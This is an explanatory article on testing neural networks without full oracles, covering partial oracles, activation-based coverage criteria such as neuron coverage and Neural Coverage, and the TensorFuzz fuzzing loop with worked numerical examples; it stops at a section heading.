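# Testing neural networks with activation feedback and automated partial oracles

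## Test oracles and why neural networks rarely have one

A test oracle is any means of deciding whether a program's output is correct for a given input. For a program that sorts a list, a few lines of code can check that the output is in order and holds the same items as the input. Nobody can write such a check for a neural network that names the object in a photograph, because there is no formal definition of what a picture of a dog looks like. The usual oracle for such a network is a person who labels each photograph, which takes time and money.

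Since 2017 researchers have combined two methods to test networks with fewer labels. A search alters existing inputs and keeps those that produce new internal states in the network. Automatic checks, called partial oracles, then detect some of the wrong outputs without new labels. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) searched fifteen networks, with 132,057 neurons in total, for inputs on which networks with the same task disagreed. In *TensorFuzz*, Odena and Goodfellow (2018) adapted coverage-guided fuzzing, which had already found many serious bugs in ordinary software. Both papers cover an earlier generation of networks, and much of their evidence comes from small classifiers of handwritten digits.

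### Kinds of oracle

William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, sorts 694 publications on the subject up to 2012 by where the oracle comes from. In 317 it comes from a formal specification, in 245 from other evidence such as an earlier version of the program, and in 76 from general knowledge, for instance that programs should not crash. The remaining 56 cover cases where no automatic oracle exists and a person has to judge.

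When no other kind of oracle is available, a person has to judge the output. Barr and colleagues describe reducing the tester's work by providing fewer tests to check or tests that are easier to understand. Machine-made inputs tend to be harder to understand, because a tester needs longer to work out what an arbitrary input represents than to recognise a familiar one.

A full specification defines which outputs are correct for every input it covers. If a program should square its input, the rule "output = input²" separates all right answers from wrong ones. Few programs have such a rule for all their behaviour, and written specifications go out of date quickly.

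Davis and Weyuker proposed the pseudo-oracle for what Weyuker called non-testable programs, which people write because they do not know the answer. A second team writes another program for the same task, and the tester runs both on the same input. If the outputs differ, at least one is wrong. This kind of comparison is called differential testing. With more than two versions, the tester can accept an output once a chosen number of versions agree on it. However, separate versions can contain the same errors and so agree on a wrong answer, as *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) points out, citing a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson.

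A partial oracle recognises some wrong outputs but cannot certify that an output is right. Without its second half, the check on the sorting program is a partial oracle, because it tests only whether the output is in order. It rejects "2, 1, 3" but accepts "1, 2" as the sorted form of "3, 1, 2", although the 3 is missing. Barr and colleagues use the term slightly differently, for an oracle that gives verdicts for only some inputs. *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) uses it as they do, and names differential testing and metamorphic testing as the most influential sources of partial oracles. Metamorphic testing checks a stated relation between the outputs for related inputs, for example, that an image should keep its label after a slight blur.

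The crash is the easiest oracle to use. A tester can see that a program has stopped with an error without knowing what the program is for, so the same check works on nearly any program and any input. Barr and colleagues note exceptions, since a tool for finding crashes may be meant to crash. The nearest thing to a crash in a neural network is a "not a number" value, which computer arithmetic produces when a calculation has no valid numerical result. Pseudo-oracles and crash checks are both partial oracles in the sense above, because neither can show that an output is right.

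### False alarms and missed faults

An oracle can raise a false alarm by flagging an acceptable output, or miss a fault by letting a wrong output pass. Barr and colleagues define both errors relative to the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right verdict. An oracle is sound if it accepts only truly acceptable outputs, so it misses no faults. It is complete if it accepts every truly acceptable output, so it raises no false alarms.

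Suppose that a tester wants to check a network that classifies handwritten digits, and uses a second, separately trained network as a pseudo-oracle. Four invented images are enough to produce every outcome:

| Image | Correct digit | Tested network | Second network | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | Passes, correctly |
| 4 with a nearly closed top | 4 | 9 | 4 | Flagged, correctly |
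| 3 in thick strokes | 3 | 3 | 8 | False alarm |
| 1 with a long upper stroke | 1 | 7 | 7 | Missed fault |

The tested network makes two mistakes, on the 4 and the 1, and the comparison catches one of them. It also flags the 3, where the second network is wrong. A crash check alone would have passed all four images, raising no false alarms but missing both faults. A rule that flagged every image would miss no faults but raise two false alarms, on the 7 and the 3. A low count of either false alarms or missed faults is therefore easy to get and means little without the other count.

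False alarms and missed faults occur in ordinary code too. *An Empirical Validation of Oracle Improvement* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a function that returns x − y, with a built-in check that the result differs from x. The check raises a false alarm when y is 0, because the correct result is then x. The paper's example of a missed fault involves a function that returns the larger of two numbers, with a check that the result is at least as large as each of them. If a bug flips the sign of the first number, the inputs −1 and −110 yield 1 instead of −1, and the check accepts the result because 1 is larger than both inputs. Also requiring the result to equal one of the inputs fixes the check. These flaws are hard to see by eye. Jahangirova and colleagues asked 39 participants whether a given check contained a false alarm, a missed fault or neither, and they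 answered correctly 29% of the time.

### Why a network's outputs are hard to check

*Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey of the field, defines the correctness of a model h as the probability that h(x) = c(x), where x is drawn from the data the model will receive in future and c(x) is the true label. Future data are not available, so developers estimate this probability on a test set of inputs that someone has already labeled. A digit classifier that labels 9,800 of 10,000 test images correctly has an estimated correctness of 0.98.

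In this definition, the function c is the oracle, and it exists only as a list of answers that people have written down. Inputs in a labelled test set have defined expected outputs, so the statement in *Software Testing for Machine Learning* that learned systems have none is too strong for them. It does hold for any input outside such a set, and a search for new failures produces only those inputs. Odena and Goodfellow drew 100,000 samples for the random baseline of one experiment, ten times the number of images in the test set of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits.

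Labeling more data is expensive, and sometimes even an expert cannot label an input by inspecting it. *Machine Learning Testing* reports that companies usually buy labels from outside firms. Pei and colleagues note that a security professional often has to run a program in an isolated environment to find out whether it is malicious, which is hard to do for large numbers of files. A formal specification would remove the need for labels, but most properties that people want from a learned model are hard to state formally, and stating them takes domain knowledge. The network's own rules don't help either, because training derives them from data and even the developers mostly do not know what they are.

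Testers do have an oracle for some inputs. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) notes that when researchers generate a time series artificially, they know the right answer in advance, apart from any randomness they added. The same is true of any input whose maker chose the answer first, but most photographs, recordings and documents are not made that way.

A learned system may also give different outputs for the same input at different times, because its developers retrain it or because some of its operations involve chance. A check that requires an exact match will then raise false alarms over harmless variation. *Machine Learning Testing* describes false alarms as rare when testing ordinary software but prevalent when testing learned models, and attributes their prevalence to the lack of reliable oracles.

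### Neurons, activations and output scores

A neural network consists of layers, and each layer consists of neurons, small units of calculation. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. Written out, with inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b, the output is

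a = max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

This number a is the neuron's activation. A neuron with weights 2 and −1 and b = 0 has the activation 1.5 for the inputs 0.9 and 0.3, and 0 for the inputs 0.1 and 0.8. Training fixes the weights, but the activations change with each input. The list of a layer's activations describes that layer's internal state while the network processes one input.

The last layer of a digit classifier outputs ten scores, one for each digit. These scores, or logits, can take any value, and the network's label is the digit with the highest score. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. Two images can receive the same label with very different scores. One may score 12 for the digit 7 and 3 for the digit 1, while another scores 5.1 and 4.9. Both are labeled 7, but a small change to the second image could change its label to 1.

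Activations carry information about what an input shows. Pei and colleagues ran 200 pairs of MNIST images through a digit classifier with 268 neurons. An image activated about 84 of them on average. Two images of the same digit shared an average of 74.2 active neurons, compared with 45.9 for images of different digits.

### Code coverage and fuzzing in ordinary software

Programmers have long measured how thorough their tests are by code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute. A branch is one of the paths a program can take depending on a condition. If no test takes a branch, the tests can't reveal a bug that lies beyond it.

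Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Plain fuzzing seldom finds an input that meets a narrow condition. Pei and colleagues describe a program that misbehaves only when its input is the four-byte hexadecimal value deadbeef. A random four-byte input has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of matching it.

Coverage-guided fuzzers such as AFL and libFuzzer do much better where a program offers intermediate steps. They maintain a corpus, a stock of inputs that starts with a few examples. The fuzzer picks an input from the corpus, changes it at random and runs the program. If the changed input takes a branch that no earlier input took, the fuzzer adds it to the corpus. Suppose the program compares the four bytes one after another. An input with the right first byte takes a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps it and then has to find only the second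 byte. If each change sets one randomly chosen byte to a random value and the fuzzer always works on its latest find, each byte takes 1,024 attempts on average and the whole value about 4,100. Coverage helps the fuzzer reach the bug, but the crash is still what identifies it.

Branch coverage gives a fuzzer little useful guidance on a neural network. As Odena and Goodfellow explain, a basic network is a series of matrix multiplications, each followed by a simple operation on every number in the result. The software that does this may contain many branches, but most of them depend on the sizes of the matrices, which the network's design fixes, and hardly at all on the input values. The software therefore runs nearly the same lines and branches for a picture of a 3 as for a picture of an 8, though the numbers it computes differ. A fuzzer guided by branch coverage would add the first image to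 its corpus and almost none after that.

In all fifteen networks that Pei and colleagues tested, ten randomly chosen test inputs executed every line of the Python code, and for most of the networks a single input was enough. Line coverage therefore cannot be used to distinguish a good set of tests from a poor one. With the same ten inputs, neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold on at least one input, ranged from 0.3% for an image network to 33.1% for a digit classifier. A measure based on activations might therefore be more useful, though low neuron coverage is not by itself evidence that testing has missed faults in the inactive neurons.

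### Choosing inputs and judging outputs

In automatic testing, Pei and colleagues separate the problem of generating inputs that exercise different parts of a network from the problem of recognising a wrong output without a person to check it. Activation feedback addresses the first problem and a partial oracle addresses the second.

Each time TensorFuzz runs an altered input, it reads one set of numbers to decide whether the network has reached a new state and another to decide whether the output meets a user-defined fault condition. It adds inputs that produce a new state to the corpus and inputs that meet the fault condition to the list of findings. Either can happen without the other. If a 7 written at an unusual slant produces activations far from any on record but is still classified as 7, the fuzzer keeps the image and reports nothing. A 4 classified as 9 is a fault even if it produces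 a state very close to an earlier one.

A new state is therefore not in itself an error, so the number of new states does not measure the number of faults. Pei and colleagues, whose method seeks both high neuron coverage and disagreements, likewise note that pursuing coverage alone may reveal few errors, while searching only for disagreements may keep finding the same underlying error in different forms.

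People still supply the seed inputs, usually from an existing test set, and the labels of those seeds wherever the check depends on them. DeepXplore can start from unlabelled images because disagreements between networks can be detected without labels, but someone has to know the correct digit to tell which network is wrong. If an alteration is slight enough that a 4 is still a 4 (label preservation), the seed's label also applies to the altered image.

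The user also decides which alterations to allow. For images, TensorFuzz adds random noise, keeps every pixel within the range of the training data, and can limit how much any single pixel changes. For text, it deletes, adds or replaces single characters, using only characters that occur in the training data. The user also sets which activations to record and how far apart two states must be to count as different. The program then picks inputs, alters them, runs the network, compares states and applies the check, repeating these steps without supervision as many times as computing resources allow.

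Testers have to specify the property to check themselves, however much computing power they have. Odena and Goodfellow specified two properties for a small language model that continued a given piece of text. The model should not repeat the same word too many times in a row, and it should not produce any of ten forbidden words. A continuation could pass both checks and still be ungrammatical, false or insulting, however many new states the search had reached.

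## What counts as a new internal state

A search that keeps inputs with new internal states needs a rule for deciding which states are new. Activations are continuous, so two images almost never produce exactly the same ones, and the rule has to ignore small differences. Most rules are based on a coverage criterion, which divides a system's possible behaviour into parts and counts how many of them a set of tests has exercised. An input is new if it raises that count.

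Suppose a tester runs inputs A, B and C, in that order, through a layer of four neurons. A neuron is active if its activation exceeds 0.5.

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Active neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1 and 3 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 and 3 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1, 2 and 3 |

Only C activates neurons 1 and 2 together; A and B do not. Whether C counts as new depends on the criterion.

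### Neuron coverage

For a set of tests T, a threshold t and a network with N neurons, neuron coverage is

NC(T) = (number of neurons n with aₙ(x) > t for at least one x in T) / N,

where aₙ(x) is the activation of neuron n on input x. Input A gives 50%, because it activates two of the four neurons. B adds neuron 2, which makes 75%. All the neurons that C activates have been active before, so coverage stays at 75% and a search guided by it discards C. Only an input that activates neuron 4 can still count as new, and after that no input can.

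In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and Kroening (2018) call neuron coverage too coarse because a few training images can bring it to 100%. According to Odena and Goodfellow, Sun's group found that 25 randomly selected images from the MNIST test set gave a digit classifier close to 100% neuron coverage.

How quickly neuron coverage rises depends on the network, the threshold and the inputs. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon and Fleming, 2019) reports that two inputs from a DeepXplore search were enough to reach 100% coverage on LeNet-1, an early and very small digit classifier. The paper's explanation is that most inputs activate every neuron in LeNet-1. This cannot be true of ordinary digits, because ten random test inputs gave an average coverage of only 30.5% over LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5. If LeNet-1 alone had reached 100%, the average would have been above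 33%.

A higher threshold leaves more coverage for later tests to add, though not always much. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) reports results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. At a threshold of 0.2, the training images alone can bring the image classifier ResNet to 100% coverage. At 0.25, the 10,000 test images added 0.026 percentage points to the coverage from the training images, and at 0.75 they added 2.15 points.

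### Sections and boundaries of a neuron's range

DeepGauge, a set of criteria that Lei Ma and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses the range of each neuron's activations on the training data. In k-multisection coverage, the tester divides this range into k equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach:

KMNC(T) = (number of sections reached) / (k × N).

Suppose all four neurons ranged from 0 to 1 in training and k is 4, which makes sixteen sections. Input A reaches four of them (25%), B reaches three more (bringing the total to 43.75%) and C reaches no new ones. With k = 10, C would count as new, but only because 0.8 and 0.9 then fall into different sections of neuron 2. If C's activation for neuron 2 were 0.8, no choice of k would make C new, since each of its four activations would have occurred before. Sun and colleagues formalise the criterion more strictly and count a neuron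 only once the tests have reached all its sections, so under their version the three inputs score 0%.

Each neuron has an upper and a lower boundary, set by its highest and lowest activations in training. Boundary coverage is the share of these 2N boundaries that the tests cross. If neuron 2 had never exceeded 0.85 in training, C would cross one boundary out of eight and raise the score from 0% to 12.5%. The maximum score is often below 100% because a ReLU neuron cannot have a negative activation. If the neuron was inactive on any training input, no test can cross its lower boundary. Sun and colleagues consider only the upper boundaries.

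Both criteria take their ranges from a training set. An image generator such as BigGAN has no fixed set of training inputs, because it starts from random numbers that can be drawn without limit. Yuan and colleagues used a sample of 32,000 inputs instead, and the resulting boundary scores followed no clear pattern.

### Combinations of neurons

DeepGauge also includes two criteria based on the k most strongly activated neurons in each layer. Top-k neuron coverage counts the neurons that have been in this group at least once. In the example, with k = 2, it is 50%, 75% and 75% after inputs A, B and C, the same as neuron coverage. The top-k neuron patterns criterion counts the different groups that have occurred. Input A produces the pattern {1, 3}, B produces {2, 3} and C produces {1, 2}, so C's pattern is new.

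Sun and colleagues took their approach from modified condition/decision coverage, a method for testing safety-critical software that aviation guidance recommends. A program may contain a decision such as "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4", which depends on three conditions. The tests have to show that each condition can change the decision independently. In a network, Sun and colleagues treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. Two inputs cover a pair of neurons, i in one layer and j in the next, if

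- neuron i has a different sign on the two inputs,
- every other neuron in i's layer keeps its sign, and
- neuron j has a different sign on the two inputs.

A neuron's sign is the sign of its weighted sum before the ReLU, with zero counted as positive. The sign-sign coverage score is the share of all such pairs that the tests cover. Full sign-sign coverage implies full neuron coverage, because a neuron that changes sign between two inputs is active on one of them.

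The activations in the example are all positive, so the dividing line can be 0.5 instead of zero. A and B differ in both neuron 1 and neuron 2, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of either neuron. A and C differ only in neuron 2, and B and C differ only in neuron 1. Adding C to the test set therefore lets the tester look for each neuron's effect on the next layer separately.

The second condition fixes the signs of the other neurons' sums but not their sizes. Sun and colleagues illustrate the definition with two small layers. The three sums in the first layer are 0.4, 0 and −0.1 on one input and −1, 2 and −1 on the other. Only the first neuron changes sign. A neuron in the next layer goes from 0.8 to −14, so the pair counts as covered. However, the weights show that the first neuron did not cause this change. Its weight is 2, so switching it off lowers the sum by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, to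 zero, which still counts as positive. The −14 comes from the second neuron, which rose from 0 to 2 and has a weight of −7. Sun and colleagues chose these inputs for easy arithmetic. In their search, they try to keep the two inputs of a pair close together, which makes this problem less likely but still possible.

The number of pairs is also a difficulty, since two adjacent layers of 100 neurons each form 10,000 pairs. Sun and colleagues covered between 86.7% and 100% of the pairs in ten digit classifiers whose hidden layers had 21 to 99 neurons each. For VGG16, a large image classifier, they grouped neurons together and sampled 2,000 pairs of groups. Yuan and colleagues left sign-sign coverage out of their comparison because computing it for modern networks took too long.

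Sekhon groups two neurons in one layer with one in the next and requires every pair within this triplet to show all four combinations of active and inactive. For example, if input A activates only neuron 1, B only neuron 2, and C both, then C counts as new, and only the combination with both inactive is missing. LeNet-5 alone has 651,720 triplets. Coverage under this criterion grows more slowly than neuron coverage. Ten random digits reached 8.9% on average over the three LeNets, and 550 inputs from a guided search reached 31%, while neuron coverage reached 98.5% under guided search.

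### Distance from stored states

Under the finest possible rule, the fuzzer stores the full list of activations for every input and treats any list it hasn't stored as new. Odena and Goodfellow point out that nearly every input would then be new, so the search would get no useful guidance. Making one pixel of input A slightly brighter might change its activations to (0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1001), and the fuzzer would keep the altered picture.

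Some of the criteria that count combinations come close to this extreme. When Yuan and colleagues recorded the ten most active neurons in each layer of ResNet50, each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images produced a new pattern, and so did each of 10,000 noisy copies made from 100 images.

TensorFuzz avoids the problem with a limit on distance. Let a(x) be the list of recorded activations for input x, treated as a point in space, and let S be the set of stored points. The input is new if

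min over s in S of ‖a(x) − s‖ > L,

where ‖ ‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance and L is a number that the user chooses. With L = 0.5, the fuzzer stores A because the store is empty, and then B, which is about 1.02 away from A. C is 0.7 away from A and about 0.84 away from B. Its nearest neighbour is therefore 0.7 away, and the fuzzer keeps it.

The same rule can discard an input that neuron coverage would count. An input D with activations (0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.55) activates neuron 4 for the first time and raises neuron coverage to 100%, but the rule discards it because it is only 0.45 from A. The distance exceeds L only if one neuron changes a lot or several change together.

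Odena and Goodfellow often got good results from recording only the logits or the layer before them. They used a fast approximate search for the nearest neighbour and left the choice of layers to trial and error. The user also has to choose the distance limit L for each network, since distances grow with the number and size of the activations. Yuan and colleagues tested a version that counts the stored points. In ResNet50, the CIFAR-10 test images added 55 points to those from the training images at a limit of 10, 19 at a limit of 20 and 9 at a limit of 50. For ImageNet, which is much larger and has 1,000 classes, every input counted as new at a limit of 10, and they had to raise the limit a hundredfold. Sun and colleagues remark that nobody can say how many neighbours a given network allows, so the count has no known maximum and cannot be expressed as a percentage.

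### Neural Coverage

Yuan and colleagues wanted a criterion without thresholds, sections or distance limits. They objected to thresholds mainly because activations are continuous. With a threshold of 0.5, activations of 0.51 and 5 count as the same, while one of 0.49 is ignored, even though the next layer receives it and its output may change as a result.

They also argue that neurons in a layer work together. They plotted the activations of two neurons in a digit classifier, and the images of each digit formed a cloud with its own shape and direction. Images of the digit 1 alone were enough to maximize the neuron coverage of these two neurons. Rotating the cloud for the digit 7 by 90 degrees should leave the older scores unchanged, even though the network would be responding to 7s very differently. A point in the empty space between two clouds is also unusual, but boundary coverage does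 not count it if each activation lies within its training range. Results also depend strongly on the settings, and users have little guidance on how to choose them.

Their criterion, Neural Coverage or NLC, measures how widely the activations in each layer spread. The covariance of neurons i and j is the average over all tests of

(aᵢ − mean of aᵢ) × (aⱼ − mean of aⱼ).

It is positive if the two neurons tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. For a layer l with m neurons,

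NLCₗ = (1/m²) × (sum over all i and j of |cov(i, j)|),

and the NLC of the network is the sum of NLCₗ over its layers. For inputs A and B, the absolute covariances add up to 0.7225, and dividing by 16 gives an NLC of about 0.045.

The calculation is quick because a program can update the covariances from the earlier means and covariances without reprocessing the earlier tests. Processing 10,000 images on ResNet50 took 4.4 seconds with NLC, 2.3 seconds with neuron coverage, and 75.9 seconds with counting stored points.

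To find out whether the criteria respond to variety, Yuan and colleagues compared the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with noisy copies of 100 of them, in one set of 100,000 copies and one of 10,000. They reasoned that the real images should score highest and the smaller set of copies lowest. These are the amounts that each set added to the coverage of the training images in ResNet50:

| Criterion | 10,000 real images | 100,000 noisy copies | 10,000 noisy copies |
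|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, t = 0.5 | 0.75% | 2.10% | 1.14% |
| Multisection coverage, k = 100 | 8.52% | 28.37% | 26.96% |
| Boundary coverage | 0% | 4.85% | 1.75% |
| Top-10 patterns | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Stored points, L = 10 | 55 | 60 | 44 |
| NLC | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

Only NLC gives the expected order, with 10,000 different pictures adding more coverage than 10,000 noisy copies of 100 pictures. Under multisection coverage, the noisy copies add three times as much as the different pictures, so a search guided by it could steadily increase coverage by adding noise.

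In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, a critical review of NLC, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) dispute the expected order. They argue that noisy copies may look alike to a person and still produce varied activations in the network. They compared how often activations of each size occurred in different sets of images. Noisy copies of 100 random images differed from the full test set by 0.0000587 on a standard measure of divergence, compared with 0.0114 for copies of 100 images chosen for their similarity. This shows that the copies can be representative of the test set on average. It is weaker evidence that they are as varied as the test set, because a random sample of 100 pictures can match the average of 10,000 and still show only a hundredth of the objects.

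### Tests that lower the score

Kim and colleagues raise the more fundamental objection that adding a test can reduce NLC. In ordinary software, a new test cannot undo what earlier tests have covered. If test set Y contains every test in test set X, a coverage function f should satisfy f(X) ≤ f(Y), a property called monotonicity.

The paper's example has a single neuron. Two tests produce activations of +10 and −10, which have a mean of 0 and a variance of 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5. The larger test set is still no worse than the smaller one, and it may be better if the added inputs are difficult borderline cases.

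The four-neuron example has the same problem, since adding C to A and B lowers NLC from about 0.045 to about 0.030. Most of the fall comes from neurons 1 and 2. On A and B, one is high whenever the other is low, so their covariance is −0.12. C is the first input on which both are high, and adding it weakens the covariance to about −0.044. Yuan and colleagues included covariances so that NLC would reflect how neurons act together, but here a new combination lowers it.

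Yuan and colleagues knew that variance can fall, so the program updates the score only when a new input would raise it and otherwise ignores the input. The score therefore depends on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the program ignores +5 and −5 and the score is 100. If +5 and −5 come first, they give 25, and the other two raise the score to 62.5, with all four tests included in the calculation. In the four-neuron example, the order A, B, C gives 0.045 and the order A, C, B gives 0.030.

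To measure how much this matters, Kim and colleagues shuffled the test images 20 times for each of three image classifiers and two collections. The lowest score was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10 and 7.46% to 10.42% below it on ImageNet. The 10.42% gap, for a version of VGG16, is between the highest and lowest of 20 runs, so most pairs of runs differed by less.

A gap of that size would not overturn the comparison of real images with noisy copies, where the scores were 1.03 and 0.47. It could matter in closer cases, such as when Yuan and colleagues halved the number of inputs per class for a BigGAN trained on ImageNet and NLC fell by only 8%. The effect of order on scores for generators is unknown because Kim and colleagues did not test them. Repeated runs without shuffling gave identical scores, so a tester can make a result repeatable by fixing the order. This does not help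 much in comparing two different test sets, because they have no order in common.

Kim and colleagues report that none of the other criteria they examined had the same shortcoming. However, the number of points that nearest-neighbour novelty stores also depends on the order of the inputs, although it never falls. Suppose that L is 0.5 and three inputs give a single neuron activations of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. In that order, the fuzzer stores 0 and 0.8. If 0.4 comes first, the fuzzer stores only that point, because the other two values are within 0.5 of it.

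Order dependence matters less in a fuzzer, which only has to decide whether to keep its latest input, than in a score for finished test sets. Kim and colleagues accept that NLC could still guide a fuzzer, apart from the problem of falling scores, but consider it unsuitable for telling developers when they have tested enough because it has no maximum. Yuan and colleagues deliberately set no maximum and advise developers to push the score as high as they can. They also say that if the variance stays level or tends to fall, the tests have generally explored nearly all the network's behaviour. This is a poor signal for stopping because, as the example with +5 and −5 shows, the variance also falls when new inputs produce moderate activations that no earlier test produced.

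### The last layer's share

NLC adds up the scores of all layers, but Kim and colleagues found that the last layer supplied more than 89% of the total in every classifier and collection they tested. The formula makes such an imbalance likely because dividing by m² corrects for the number of neurons in a layer but not for the size of their activations, and covariances grow with the square of that size. A layer whose activations are ten times as large as those of an otherwise identical layer contributes a hundred times as much.

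This may matter little, since later layers tend to represent more abstract and meaningful features. TensorFuzz often deliberately records only the logits. But Yuan and colleagues meant NLC to describe every layer, and a test set that produced many new states in the early layers would hardly change the total. Kim and colleagues suggest reporting a separate score for each layer. But one test set may then score higher than another on one layer and lower on a different layer, so neither is better overall.

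Adding up absolute covariances also hides how the neurons are related. Kim and colleagues give two cases with three neurons, each with a variance of 4. In the first, neuron 2 has a covariance of 1 with both neuron 1 and neuron 3. In the second, neurons 1 and 3 have a covariance of 2, and neuron 2 has a covariance of 0 with both. The absolute values in the covariance matrix add up to 16 in both cases.

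They propose using the determinant of the table of covariances instead, a number that reflects the volume over which the activations spread. It is 56 in the first case and 48 in the second. They acknowledge that the determinant takes longer to compute and does not solve the problems of falling scores and order. Another weakness is that it is zero until there are more tests than neurons in the layer, and it stays zero as long as any neuron has the same activation on every test. It is zero for inputs A, B and C. One ReLU neuron that never becomes active would keep a layer's determinant at zero however many tests the developers ran.

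### The price of thresholds and of doing without them

A threshold turns coverage into a checklist. Once a test activates a neuron or reaches a section, that item stays checked, so the score never falls and the order of the tests doesn't affect the final score. Because the list has a fixed length, testers can report coverage as a percentage and set a target. But the score ignores differences within an item, such as the difference between 0.51 and 5. A few images are enough to complete a short list, while many of the items checked on a very long one may reflect only noise. The result also depends strongly on the chosen threshold or number of sections, as Yuan and colleagues show.

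NLC uses no thresholds, so small differences count and there is nothing to set, but its scores can fall, depend on the order of the tests and have no upper limit. Dividing a continuous measure into sections afterwards avoids these problems, but it requires choosing the sections and their limits. Surprise coverage does this with the distance between a test's activations and those of the training data.

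Kim and colleagues think that a continuous measure based on volume could avoid both falling scores and order dependence, though it might take a lot of computation and be hard to express as a percentage. For a single neuron, the simplest such measure is the distance between the lowest and highest activation. This distance is 20 for activations of +10 and −10, and remains 20 when the tester adds +5 and −5, in any order. It would also remain 20 if the tester added a hundred different activations between −10 and +10, so a search guided by it would discard every input that produced them.

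## Searching for inputs that break a stated property

A fuzzer uses a novelty rule to choose which altered inputs to keep, but it needs a separate test to identify faulty outputs. In TensorFuzz, the user writes this test as an objective function, a short piece of code that checks selected outputs of the network and flags the unacceptable ones.

In 2019 Odena and Goodfellow, joined by Catherine Olsson and David Andersen, published a second version of their paper, which combined fuzzing with property-based testing. In this kind of testing, a person states a property that a function should always satisfy, and a program generates inputs to look for violations. For example, the tester of a compression program might require that compressing and then decompressing a file returns the original, which can be checked without writing down the file's correct compressed form.

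A property has the form "for every allowed input x, the output f(x) satisfies P". One violation disproves it, but proving it by testing requires trying every allowed input. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with 256 possible values each, which allows about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ images.

The user also has to connect the fuzzer to the code under test. *Finding Bugs in TensorFlow with LibFuzzer* (2017), a programmer's blog post about fuzzing Google's machine-learning library, recommends fuzzers for everyday development. It adds that fuzzers will not find every bug and that programmers have to write adapters to connect them to individual functions.

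### The TensorFuzz loop

TensorFuzz picks inputs from its corpus, alters them, runs the network, compares the new activations with the stored ones and applies the objective function, and it repeats this until the user stops it. Odena and Goodfellow found that choosing inputs uniformly at random worked acceptably, but that favouring recent additions was faster. Their reasoning was that a recent addition is more likely to lead to further new states. If the fuzzer added input k at time tₖ, the probability of choosing it at time t is

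pₖ = exp(tₖ − t) / (sum over all inputs j of exp(tⱼ − t)).

Suppose the corpus holds three inputs, added at times 1, 2 and 3. At time 3 their weights are e⁻² ≈ 0.135, e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368 and e⁰ = 1, which add up to 1.503. The fuzzer therefore chooses the oldest input about 9% of the time, the middle one about 24% and the newest about 67%.

The current time t appears in every term and cancels out, so an input becomes less likely to be chosen only when the fuzzer adds newer ones. If it adds nothing for an hour, the probabilities stay at 9%, 24% and 67%. However, the probabilities depend heavily on the unit of time. If the fuzzer added inputs at times 10, 20 and 30, it would choose the newest more than 99.99% of the time. Even if it adds one input per unit of time, the oldest of eleven has a probability of only about 0.003%. The search therefore mostly chooses recent inputs and seldom returns to the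 seeds.

The fuzzer alters inputs it has already altered, so changes accumulate. If each round adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to a pixel, the total after 25 rounds has a standard deviation of 0.5, before any clipping. The user's limit on pixel changes applies to the total distance from the original seed. With a limit of 0.4, a pixel that starts at 0.5 stays between 0.1 and 0.9 after any number of rounds.

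TensorFuzz runs the network on batches of altered inputs because graphics processors handle many inputs in parallel. The same input can produce different coverage on different runs if the network uses random operations or the hardware adds numbers in a varying order. When this happens, TensorFuzz stores the input twice.

### How new states can lead to a fault

Cross-entropy, a common loss function, is an example of how the loop can reach a rare fault. A loss function measures how wrong a network's outputs are, and training adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Cross-entropy takes the logarithm of each class's probability, multiplies it by 1 for the correct class and by 0 for every other class, adds up the products and reverses the sign of the sum.

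If a classifier's lowest score is d below its highest, the softmax gives the lowest-scoring class a probability of at most e⁻ᵈ. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero, so this probability becomes zero once d exceeds roughly 104. Its logarithm is then minus infinity. If the class is not the correct one, the program multiplies that logarithm by 0, which gives "not a number". Adding this to the other products makes the whole loss "not a number".

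In the following invented run, the fuzzer records only d, and a state is new if it is more than 20 from every stored state. The corpus starts with a seed for which d is 10. Each row shows a change to the input the fuzzer kept most recently.

| Gap d | Distance from nearest stored gap | Loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 25 | Finite | Kept |
| 41 | 6 | Finite | Discarded |
| 60 | 25 | Finite | Kept |
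| 86 | 26 | Finite | Kept |
| 105 | 19 | Not a number | Reported, not kept |
| 108 | 22 | Not a number | Reported and kept |

No single alteration in this run raises d by more than 26, so altering the seed once could not have taken it past 104. The fuzzer passes 104 because it keeps the images with d at 35, 60 and 86, even though none of them is a fault. The image at 105 is a fault but does not reach a new state, so the fuzzer adds it to the list of findings but not to the corpus. The correct digit may have the highest score throughout, so the loss can fail even when the label is right.

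### Non-finite values in a digit classifier

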